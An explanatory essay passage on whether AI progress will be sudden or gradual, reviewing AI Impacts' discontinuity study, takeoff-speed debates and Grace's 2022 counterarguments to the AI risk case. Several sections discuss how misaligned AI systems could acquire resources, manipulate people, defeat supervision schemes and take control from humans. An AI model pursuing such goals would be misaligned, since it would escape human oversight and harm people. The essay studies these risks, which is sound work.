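| Brain scaling | Small differences in brain size seem to bring large differences in ability, so more hardware might too | If hardware were such a cheap way to improve, developers would already be using a great deal of it |
| Deployment scaling | Once one AGI exists, copies are cheap | The copies would replace slightly worse software that was already everywhere |
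| Training and testing | Finding a design takes far more computing power than running it, so the finder could run vast numbers | The same as for deployment scaling |
| Starting high | A new technology may begin at a high level on a measure that used to be zero | If the measure mattered, some broader and older measure would jump as well |
| AlphaZero | This program, which learned several games, may itself have been a jump | One case among many areas of AI would not change much |
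| Uneven skills | A machine that matches people on every skill a job needs will far exceed them on some | This happens whenever one process replaces another, and jumps are still rare |

AI Impacts acknowledged that several of the eleven arguments are variants of one another. It also suspected that it had missed a stronger form of the argument about training and testing, which other people seemed to find compelling.

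### The base rate after 2020

By 2018 AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years, and it described jumps of that size as rare. Its documented cases were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes". By 2020 the study had found at least one such jump in each of 20 trends, out of 38 examined. Rocket cars were no longer a clear case, because Grace found sharp changes in how fast land speed records rose but no robust discontinuity.

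Part of the gap between "rare" and 20 out of 38 arises because the study favoured trends that were likely to contain jumps. The 2018 claim was also only about "natural and desirable metrics", which excludes contrived ones that could rise suddenly if one rich person took an interest. Ship size is less contrived than that, but most of the jumps in the study come from product features like it.

Leaving those features out lowers the count, but jumps are still not rare. According to Grace, the other 22 trends averaged 0.7 discontinuities each, including 0.3 that were worth a century or more of progress. Some of these century-sized jumps are not robust.

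"Extremely low" is therefore accurate only for the yearly rate. The 14 percent of progress that came in large robust jumps is a better starting point for judging how AI will pass human level, though it is probably too high. Even a 5 percent chance of such a jump would justify some preparation, because it could give one developer an unbeatable lead.

AI Impacts has left the passage largely unchanged. The wiki version of the page lists its last update as May 26, 2020, six weeks after the study's. By then AI Impacts had reworded the opening sentence to say that it did not know of "seemingly compelling arguments" for a jump, but had kept the extremely low base rate, the five examples and the remark that the investigation was unfinished. In August 2026 the page on the main site still had the older opening. Both versions therefore give a lower base rate than the group's own data support.

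The group used the outdated base rate both as its starting estimate and as evidence against individual arguments for jumps. It reasoned that if a mechanism such as cheap copying or uneven skills caused jumps, they would be common across technologies, and they are not. When jumps turn out to be more common than the old figure suggested, the starting estimate rises and some of the group's replies to those arguments weaken.

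The uneven skills argument is the clearest case. AI Impacts said it would reconsider this argument if it had missed a trend of such jumps elsewhere. Aeroplanes were already far faster than ships by the time they had the range to cross the ocean, which was the last ability they needed to replace them. The telegraph cables and the intercontinental missile also replaced something older and slower, so four of the study's ten clearest events fit the pattern. All four concern speed across the Atlantic, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but they are the kind of jump the group had said it was looking for.

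Another problem with rejecting the arguments one at a time is that someone could find each of them weak and still reasonably think a jump is more likely than the base rate suggests. As an illustration, if five of the arguments were independent and each had only a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be about 23 percent.

### Sudden, fast and dangerous

The claim that AI will not progress suddenly is easy to confuse with two stronger claims, that it will not progress fast and that it will not be dangerous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post that grew partly out of conversations with Kokotajlo, tries to distinguish sudden progress from fast but continuous progress, because people often confuse them.

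AI prices can fall quickly without any jump. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. If a price steadily halves every few months, the discontinuity is zero under AI Impacts' formula. A jump can also occur without sustained progress afterward. Building heights jumped, beginning with the Pyramid of Djoser, but soon stopped rising.

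In 2018, Grace thought the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this "seems less likely", so she found evidence against a jump somewhat reassuring. AI Impacts was more specific on its 2018 page, where it said that two outcomes arguably require a large discontinuity. In one, a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and in the other, everything depends on a single deployment of AI. Evidence against jumps therefore makes plans for those two outcomes less urgent, but not plans for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes.

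### AI progress in 2026, in years of earlier progress

The two calculations below apply AI Impacts' formula to recent data on AI. They are not the group's own.

One uses Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had put the trend at about 14 points a year.

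5 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.36 years, or about four months

Strictly, the jump is smaller than that, because the formula subtracts the progress the trend would have brought between the two releases. The figure is also rough, for two reasons. Bogaart and colleagues found that the score was higher than the trend from before Astra predicted, and measured against that trend, the jump would also include some of Astra's own gain. Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so older and newer scores may not be fully comparable.

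None of this could turn a four-month discontinuity into a ten-year one. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to score 140 points above it to count as even a ten-year discontinuity, and the highest score so far is 174. The formula sets a very high bar for any technology that is already improving quickly, and such a technology can change dramatically while showing only a small discontinuity.

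The result for mathematics is very different. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier rate was less than one problem a year, or less than half a problem every six months.

(32 − 0.47) ÷ 0.94 ≈ 33.5 years

The true earlier rate was lower than 0.94, so the result is more than 33 years. The result also doesn't depend on a few unusually quiet decades, because 32 problems would have taken eight years even at the pace of the best earlier year, which had four solutions.

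The two figures differ so much mainly because their baselines differ. The index started from a trend that AI companies had already made steep. Mathematicians had been solving famous problems at a slow and fairly steady rate, so the arrival of capable AI stands out in that record.

A jump on this measure also may not have a large effect on the world. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the hundreds of results OpenAI released that October, but he expected practical uses to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

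### A jump or a steeper slope

If a gain of 33 years came from a single advance, it would be what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity, a jump of 10 to 100 years. But djbinder's count covers six months, and a series of results may instead mean that the rate of progress has changed.

The result depends heavily on how often one takes a measurement. With one data point for the whole half-year, the formula gives more than 33 years. If the 32 solutions had come evenly, there would have been about five a month, and each month would have been worth less than six years at a rate of 0.94 a year. No month would count as a discontinuity, and from the third month on, AI Impacts' method would treat the faster pace as the new trend.

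The solutions came unevenly. Leech and colleagues describe how OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on a single Tuesday in October. Those problems included 90 from an AI-compiled list of the top 500. If the release covered a similar share of djbinder's hundred problems, it contained solutions to about 18 of them, which amounts to about 19 years of progress in one day.

However, a release date is when a company published its results, and the model had not produced them all that day. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of roughly three hours of ordinary computing. The half-year's results also came from more than one model and more than one company, which counts against the view that the model was the single advance and the papers were its output.

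Even the Riemann hypothesis was proved in a rapid series of steps, though experts had expected one leap. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on one line. OpenAI's October papers include a proof that none lie in the outer quarter of the strip where they could be. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof came about six weeks later.

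Most plausibly, both happened, with a jump when the first sufficiently capable models arrived and a faster rate afterward. Grace had found that most of the trends whose growth rate changed sharply also had a jump. At 32 problems every six months, djbinder's list would run out within about a year, so it can't provide evidence on this for long.

In its discussion of AlphaZero on the 2018 page, AI Impacts said it would think further jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity and people had been working on the relevant measure beforehand. It added that such a case might raise its estimate by more than the change in the base rate alone would, because the case would suggest that the popular expectation of jumps was well founded. If the 2026 results count as a jump, they appear to meet both conditions, since mathematicians have certainly worked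 hard on their most famous problems.

Others have argued about recent AI progress in similar terms. In November 2026 the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a graph from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing the capabilities of Anthropic's models. Unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public ones from the same dates, and dprkay converted this gap into three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. AI Impacts uses the same conversion, but it is a natural way to use a trend line, so it isn't evidence that dprkay got it from the group. dprkay expected a substantial jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and a moderate acceleration afterwards. METR had argued against a jump alone, and dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well.

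nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of comments, described changes of slope only. In a comment from November 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that the best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling of their own in late 2025.

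People have attributed Anthropic's doubling to AI coding agents that help develop the next models. That would be an early sign of the feedback loop that AI Impacts wanted strong evidence for in 2018. nostalgebraist suspects instead that the gains came from training models to reason, and that Anthropic got them about a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's very similar acceleration supports this view, because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain it. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has had one boost, and the feedback loop is not yet visible in the index.

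## How researchers cited and disputed the discontinuity study

Researchers cited AI Impacts' work on sudden progress well before the group's main update to its historical study in 2020. Most cited it in passing, to support assuming that AI will improve gradually unless someone shows otherwise. Those who disagreed doubted that much could be learned about AI from data on ships and telegraphs, but they seldom questioned the data itself.

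### Two essays, one day apart

AI Impacts published its page on jumps around AGI on February 23, 2018, and Christiano published his essay on takeoff speeds the next day. He proposed a test based on economic growth, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has seen in modern times.

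Christiano argued that weaker AI should transform the world before AGI arrives, because a worse version of something is easier to build and a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. He wrote that this reasoning had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. When he shared the essay on a forum, he linked to AI Impacts as having written on the same topic. He attributed no finding to the group, so the citation is accurate but isn't evidence of influence.

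AI Impacts' later data support Christiano's premise but complicate his conclusion. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked very poorly and failed after about a month, yet it was one of the largest jumps in the study. A bad first version can therefore be far ahead of the old technology on one measure. Christiano's point about economic impact may still hold, since such a slow cable does not transform an economy.

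Yudkowsky's first reaction appeared in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that Grace's piece "already raises the level of debate by a lot", but he wanted many of its steps spelled out. For example, he did not see why it mattered that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, when hominids had become good at science so quickly.

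He also couldn't tell whether Grace was using average rates of technological progress as evidence about how effort turns into results in AI research, or grouping AI with other technologies and then demanding strong proof from anyone who thought it was different. The complaint is fair, because several of the page's replies rely on jumps being rare without explaining why.

In the same post, Soares said that people usually applied the word "discontinuity" to misreadings of his view. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and some of the resulting systems to improve much faster than others. A new system might "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon". His example was AlphaZero, whose learning had no massive jumps. Its designers had taken apart and rebuilt the architecture of the earlier Go program AlphaGo, and the new system learned much faster.

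Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one, not a jump during the training of a single system. By that definition, Soares was predicting a discontinuity after all. If a new system surpasses all human knowledge in an afternoon, the next point on a graph of the best AI systems will be far above the trend, even if that system learned smoothly.

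### Waiting for a rebuttal

Fourteen months after the two essays appeared, a LessWrong user called them forceful and well-received takedowns of the arguments for fast takeoff, and asked where the rebuttals were. Bensinger answered that MIRI had not had time to write a full response, and that its silence did not mean it agreed.

Bensinger gave two sources of disagreement. Some people at MIRI suspected that computing power was already ahead of algorithms, so a new algorithm could have a large effect at once, and they also thought AGI was more likely to need new insights. He imagined two people in the early twentieth century arguing about an atomic bomb before they understood nuclear physics. Someone who pictured improved TNT would expect a much smaller explosion than someone who pictured a small Sun. He added that this was only an analogy, and that he was not arguing that AI would jump because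 other technologies sometimes had.

Another commenter complained that AI Impacts' page read as though its author had written the conclusion first. Nearly all the replies on the page do favor the same conclusion, but the page also lists the evidence that would change its author's mind, which a one-sided brief usually wouldn't do.

Søren Elverlin, who had presented Christiano's essay to a reading group, proposed comparing AI with algorithms instead of with technology in general. He gave the example of matrix multiplication, where he said four insights had cut the time for one large problem from a decade to a year, then to a day, then to a second. Christiano objected that Strassen's algorithm, a famous early improvement, is slower than the textbook method for most matrices of reasonable size, including every matrix that anyone could multiply in the 1970s.

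Elverlin replied that, according to Wikipedia, Strassen's method is faster for matrices with more than about a hundred rows. Another of his four insights was splitting the work among many computers, which people do in practice. He acknowledged that histories of algorithms favour the most impressive cases, which makes them a biased guide to how often such leaps happen. AI Impacts' own sample had a similar problem, and only two of its 38 trends came from AI, so it had no better data on algorithms.

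### Four optimistic researchers

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and two AI safety researchers, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah. All four thought that AI safety would probably be solved without special effort from the people most worried about it. Shah summarised the conversations in his Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, and wrote that the four "find discontinuities relatively unlikely".

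Hanson, Gleave, Christiano and Shah had different reasons for optimism about AI risk. Hanson expected progress in AI to be incremental because it is in most fields of technology, and he thought AGI might take centuries. Gleave argued that progress in AI seemed to come from using more computing power rather than from fundamental insights. Christiano saw several separate ways the argument for doom could fail. He estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that concerted work could halve that loss. Shah expected problems to show up in advance, and expected AI researchers to solve them because nobody wants to build a system that works against its owner.

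Only Hanson argued from the kind of evidence AI Impacts was collecting, and the newsletter does not attribute any of the four views to the group's study. Their agreement is weak evidence of what the field thought, since AI Impacts was talking to people who were already optimistic.

Shah's own numbers show how much can depend on the question of jumps. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent without additional work by people focused on the long-term future. If progress were discontinuous, he put it at 70 percent, though with far more uncertainty. The overall figure has to combine the two cases:

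10% = (chance of a jump × 70%) + (chance of no jump × risk without a jump)

Even if all the risk came from jumps, the chance of a jump could be at most 10 ÷ 70, or about 14 percent. If it was 5 percent, raising it to 15 percent would add about six percentage points to Shah's overall risk, more than half of his original estimate. For someone with his views, a modest error in the base rate would therefore change the risk estimate a great deal.

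### What people said the study showed

Sammy Martin, who wrote the post distinguishing sudden progress from fast progress, cited the historical study in early 2020. He credited AI Impacts with confirming that jumps usually happen where basic physical facts imply them, as when people switch to a new method of travel or communication. Six of the ten clearest events fit this pattern: nuclear weapons, the superconductor, the two telegraph cables, the transatlantic flight and the missile.

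It fits the other four less well. The Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun probably had more to do with what someone wanted to build. The George Washington Bridge is a mixed case. AI Impacts notes that its designers used a new theory to make it much thinner than usual for its length. But it also notes that the crossing may have been unusually valuable, since the bridge later became the world's busiest for motor vehicles.

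In discussing the study, Martin wrote that there were enough examples of jumps that people who expect one do not face a "colossal burden of proof". His view matches Grace's 2020 results more closely than the "extremely low base rate" on AI Impacts' own 2018 page does.

Aaron Gertler, a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted the 2020 update there. The comments were short and friendly. One reader wanted a note explaining why the question mattered to that audience, and nobody disputed any of the figures. Shah's newsletter later summarised a post about the different meanings of "discontinuity" and linked to the update as an example of research on sharp breaks from an earlier trend. The citation is accurate, but it uses only the update's definition, not its results.

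Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, did much to make doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk respectable in 2020, but he relied little on AI Impacts. In a long podcast interview released that year, he questioned whether a single system's abilities were likely to jump massively. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) lists two essays by Grace among the works discussed in the show, including "How far can AI jump?", but neither the 2018 page nor the historical study. Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release, after the 2018 page was published but before the 2020 update.

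In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel said Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier, before AI Impacts existed. Of the newer work, he singled out Christiano's 2018 essay as influential. According to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, Garfinkel coined that term for a jump from mostly inconsequential AI to extremely capable AI, to distinguish it from an explosion of progress after AGI arrives.

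Some readers took away a stronger result than Grace had reported. One LessWrong user remembered the message of the 2020 update as "discontinuities barely happen at all", with nuclear weapons as a doubtful exception, and was surprised by the number of jumps when rereading it about two years later. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes Christiano as having taken over the gradualist case from Hanson, and uses Grace's examples to support the idea that technology always develops gradually. Her results do not support "always", since about a third of the trends contained at least one large, clear jump.

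### Whether AI belongs with ships and telegraphs

On September 14, 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed their disagreement on a Discord server, as *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* recounts. Christiano defended a gradual takeoff, in which investment and ability rise continuously and the economy is already growing extremely fast by the time AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected AGI to bring an abrupt phase change.

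In a follow-up discussion that month, Christiano based his view on the general claims that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the larger the reward, the more people are already trying. He inferred that a small idea should rarely have an enormous effect in a large industry, where many people have already been looking for one.

Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said this wasn't enough to show that AI would develop gradually. He said Christiano also needed to show that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, and that several groups would first spend $10 billion and already get large benefits from it. Yudkowsky thought that core research teams often stop getting much better beyond about 50 people, so a small group might build AGI first.

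Bensinger objected to the historical comparison. He imagined telling someone in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day allow a bomb that could destroy a city. He wrote that the history of boat and building sizes would be "a negligible input" to an estimate of how much more than a city the bomb might destroy. Many of AI Impacts' jumps come from those two subjects. He added that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in the form of humans. He compared asking how often technologies in general do so to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books.

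Shah defended the comparison, arguing that if discoveries in many fields rarely have a huge effect at once, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. A forecaster should therefore expect the pattern to continue until there is specific evidence against it. He used a reference class in which one technology in twenty had such an effect, which gives a starting estimate of 5 percent. "Entirely new physics" would justify moving away from that number, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He thought much of the disagreement came from Yudkowsky regarding general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do.

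Bensinger's bookshop example is a good argument against the view that AI cannot transform the world, but a weaker one against AI Impacts. The human example shows how much a general intelligence can eventually do, but not how far the first general AI will be ahead of the best machine before it, which is what AI Impacts was trying to estimate.

Later evidence favours Shah's view of general intelligence. Bensinger used "AGI" to mean AI that could do sciences such as biochemistry and particle physics, as humans can even though evolution never prepared them for it. AI systems built on neural networks now do original mathematics at the highest level. A jump is therefore less likely to come from an unexpected invention outside the mainstream. Jumps could still happen within the mainstream, and the recent burst of mathematical results may include one.

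Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic test, at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He had described his threshold as one that would break any plausible historical precedent, but AI Impacts' data contradicted that claim. Someone pointed out that AI Impacts had examined estimates of world output and found two precedents, roughly around the agricultural revolution, in which the economy doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long.

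Christiano accepted that he was wrong and rewrote the description, but left the 30 percent unchanged. He was sceptical of the numbers, which combine many estimates of ancient population with an assumption that output per person barely changed. The correction came from AI Impacts' work on economic growth rather than its study of 38 trends. It also made fast takeoff look slightly less unusual, whereas people normally used the group's work to argue the opposite.

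### Sempere's 24 percent

Sempere's survey of 50 technologies gave Shah a higher starting figure to respond to. Sempere judged that bladed weapons, condoms and hearing aids had "probably not" made a jump, that the diesel car had made a medium one, and that aluminium and radar had made big ones. Sempere's upper estimate for big jumps was 24 percent, or 12 of the 50 technologies.

Shah thought 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. But he put the chance of a huge jump around human-level AI well below 5 percent, before allowing for the possibility that his reasoning was wrong. People had worked on AI for sixty years and were putting great effort into it, so he expected they had already found the easy improvements. Nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump. The jump people feared was also much larger than most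 of Sempere's, and it had to come at a particular moment.

He then went through the twelve technologies.

| Shah's view | Technologies | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps due to physics | Nuclear weapons, spaceflight | Both also took a huge effort |
| Relevant to AI, or possibly so | Printing, aluminium, rockets | He wanted to see numbers for rockets |
| A step from nothing to something | Aviation, PCR (a method of copying DNA) | Few people had been trying before |
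| Jumps on a neglected measure | Petroleum, cars | Little earlier effort had gone into the amount of petroleum used or the speed of making cars |
| Consistent with gradual progress | Radar, radio, transistors | Radar got more effort, radio improved in many steps, and an important transistor began slow and unreliable |

Another commenter supported his doubt about transistors with figures from the economist William Nordhaus. They show that computing power per dollar was improving at practically the same rate before and after the 1959 invention of the MOSFET, the transistor in question.

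Shah, a sceptic of sudden progress, relied on AI Impacts for printing, aluminium and radio. He counted printing as a jump based on the group's work, although Grace did not consider that jump robust.

His point about timing applies to Sempere's figure, because a jump somewhere in a field's history may happen far from the level of interest. But it doesn't lower AI Impacts' 14 percent, which is already an estimate of the chance that a jump carries a technology past a given level. Shah's points about effort and known causes are better reasons for a lower estimate.

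### Jumps that money buys

A technology can also jump because someone suddenly spends much more on it. In a forum discussion of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, one commenter recalled that this had caused several of the jumps AI Impacts found. The history of the transatlantic telegraph supports this. AI Impacts found that most of the eight-year delay between the first two cables was apparently due to a lack of backing. Cyrus West Field, the businessman behind the cables, kept raising money and forming new companies, and may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

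Another commenter replied that this makes jumps in AI less likely, because analysts can forecast spending separately. Suppose the United States had been running a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, at a cost of about $1 trillion. The largest known projects then cost about $100 million, so the secret one would be 10,000 times as large. That is a little over 13 doublings. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power behind the largest AI systems was doubling every 3.4 months:

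13.3 doublings × 3.4 months ≈ 45 months

Even this enormous project would be less than four years ahead of the trend, short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

The calculation works only if the trend is that steep. If spending doubled once a year, the same project would be more than 13 years ahead and would count as a moderate discontinuity. In both cases it would have 10,000 times the resources of its nearest rival, and the rival would care more about that ratio than about the number of years.

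### Choosing the measure

Whether GPT-3 looks like a jump also depends on the measure. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while the largest earlier language model, released only about four months before, had 17 billion. But GPT-3 predicted text about as well as earlier models' results had suggested a model of its size would.

Even GPT-3's increase in size is small by AI Impacts' formula. The largest models had grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion in roughly a year, or about 3.5 doublings. GPT-3 added 3.4 doublings in four months, compared with about 1.2 at the earlier rate. The difference equals only seven or eight months of progress at that rate.

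The commenter who had raised investment argued that researchers should not settle on one measure in advance. GPT-3 might be on trend at predicting text and still be a jump in reasoning or writing code, and a jump on any strategically important measure would matter. The other commenter agreed that GPT-3 could have been such a jump. With enough measures, though, someone will find a jump somewhere, so researchers have to decide which measures are important enough to count.

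A harsher critic, commenting on a later AI Impacts post about patterns in major inventions, attacked the whole approach. The critic argued that people can find whatever pattern they like by choosing the technology, period and measure after the fact, and that even a sudden AI takeover would look smooth close up. The critic would rather have studied the physics because, in their view, measurements of atomic masses in the early twentieth century could have revealed how powerful nuclear weapons would be, unlike the rate of improvement in conventional explosives.

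The post's author replied that the patterns were tendencies, not laws. Lasers had at least as great a physical advantage over other light sources as nuclear weapons had over TNT, but the first laser was not very useful. New laser designs were cheap to try, so nobody had to make the first one practical. Enriched uranium was so expensive that the builders of the first atomic bombs had a strong reason to get them right the first time. The author thought nuclear weapons belonged in the same class as AGI, and that their history should make people more worried about AGI.

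The critic is right that a determined analyst can make almost any history look smooth, and AI Impacts' hyperbola for naval ships is an example. But the group's standard method found 88 jumps, so it does not make everything look gradual. The physics-based approach worked for nuclear weapons because physicists could measure the energy in an atom, but nobody has a comparable measurement for intelligence.

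The author of that AI Impacts post left out many of the records for tall structures and large ships, because they seemed to come from someone's wish to build something big rather than from better technology. A commenter objected that the post still drew too many of its examples from the discontinuity study, and that AI might develop more like computers, guns or phones. The author replied that this was basically right.

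### Smooth progress that is still too fast

Some readers accepted that AI might improve without a sudden jump but still worried about the result. Lukas Gloor, who answered the 2019 question about rebuttals, pointed out that companies do not release a new leading system every day. If they released one every two months and the curve of progress was steep enough, he argued, each system could be vastly better than the last. A project two months ahead might then be able to overpower everyone else, even with no break in the underlying curve.

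Kokotajlo, one of the study's primary authors, had a similar worry. In a 2019 essay, he described how a gradual takeoff could still give one project decisive power. In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries early in the transition but still benefit from everyone else's. Their own AI speeds up their research, and the front-runner gets the largest speedup. Leaks and spying reduce its lead from one year to six months. By then, Kokotajlo suggested, six months might be worth as much as a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

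Those numbers imply that innovation would be 30 to 300 times as fast as it was then, so even a short lead would allow the company to do an enormous amount. Kokotajlo did not think this outcome was guaranteed, or even necessarily probable. His scenario is compatible with the study, which measured how far a technology got ahead of its own past, not how far one competitor got ahead of another. But it weakens the inference that if there is no jump, there will be no single winner, which had made evidence against jumps reassuring. In another essay, Kokotajlo called world GDP, which Christiano's test depended on, an overrated measure of takeoff speed.

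In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy later estimated how long fast but continuous progress would take to get from AI that could perform 20 percent of the tasks people do to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy, he then simulated how quickly human investment and AI's own contribution to research would deliver that increase, and the median result was three years. The report thanks Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares, who were on different sides of the debate, for feedback.

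Effective compute would have to double about every 2.7 months on average to grow 10,000-fold in three years. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year even if progress was continuous, and a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five years. One reason it might be short was that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, so the step from AI that does a fifth of the work to AI that does all of it might be small.

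Gradual progress would still help in one way, as Martin had argued in 2020. Some plans for keeping AI safe use weaker systems to supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise the next. A large jump would probably defeat such a plan, because the supervisor would be too far behind. A fast but continuous takeoff might not defeat it, since intermediate systems could still do the supervising, even if each was the best in the world for only a few weeks.

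## The 2022 arguments about AI goals, and the replies

AI progress, whether sudden or gradual, need not be fatal as long as the resulting systems pursue aims that people can live with. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the usual reasons to expect otherwise and listed the gaps she saw in them. She drew the argument from "countless conversations" in the AI risk community and some reading, and she posted her list before reviewing others' writing. The gaps are therefore steps she couldn't fill in herself, and she acknowledged that others might already have filled some of them.

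### The basic case in three steps

By superhuman AI, Grace means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The basic case makes three claims about them:

1. Any given superhuman system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it tends to bring about some outcome.
2. The outcomes that these systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
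3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

People give several reasons for the first claim. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a user can state an objective and leave the planning to the system. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. And "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goals will become more consistent in pursuing them. For example, if a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, a trader could keep swapping fruit with it indefinitely and charge a small fee each time, so the system has a reason to repair its preferences.

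The second claim rests partly on the idea that most goals give a system some reason to control everything, and that even a goal close to human goals could lead to a future with almost no value. A deadly goal can also be useful for a while. For example, an AI whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm society. Even if people agreed on a good goal, nobody knows how to train a system to have exactly that goal.

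Grace has two objections to the first claim and four to the second. Her remaining objections concern whether AI could overpower humanity and whether the same argument would wrongly imply that corporations are dangerous too.

### Utility maximizers and a tidying robot

"Goal-directed" can describe very different machines, and Grace doubts that people will build the kind the argument requires. The dangerous kind is a utility maximizer, which gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and always does whatever it believes will lead to the highest number. Such a system often has a reason to control anything that might help it get there. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could settle on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they would compete for it.

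No physical machine is a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculation is too large. Grace calls machines that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents", and she thinks they fall along something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end. A system far along the spectrum might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a vast mining empire. Humans may not be very far along, but she finds them similar enough to maximizers to be alarming. A "weak pseudo-agent" makes some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like a maximizer than a human does.

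Her example is a household robot built from a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it would not look for new ways to tidy, and it might fail in unfamiliar circumstances. It would also be under no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself.

Grace argues that buyers may prefer less goal-directed machines. If a powerful maximizer does great damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, a weaker one should cause smaller problems for the same reason, and customers will notice. The most profitable machine would then be only moderately goal-directed, though probably still more so than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on people other than buyers. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow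 rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A commenter pointed out that effective altruist organisations seem to look for the second kind.

Grace also doubts that a system repairing its own preferences must become coherent. Suppose the system with circular preferences also likes oranges as much as bananas. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it sets the two equal. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so the trader can keep charging it. She thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

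Her other objection to the first claim is that the basic case includes no estimate of how strong each pressure toward goal-directedness is, or of how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. The required amount is more than a rock has and perhaps less than a perfect maximizer has. Without these estimates, the pressures could be real but work too slowly to matter.

### New and strange routes

Soares's brief reply to this part of the list was that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist "but won't matter". AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued more fully for a similar conclusion. They dropped utility maximization from the argument and called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective. By that definition, even the tidying robot is goal-directed.

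Jenner and Treutlein argued that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. They agreed that an AI could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But they said that a system that reliably does something humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find new and strange methods. Grace had said that weak pseudo-agents wouldn't find such methods. Jenner and Treutlein argued that most of them involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

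They expected people to keep asking AI for harder things. Some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are hard in themselves, while others become hard through competition. A political party might win one election with an AI that places advertisements very effectively, but once the other party has a similar AI, it would need a stronger one to win.

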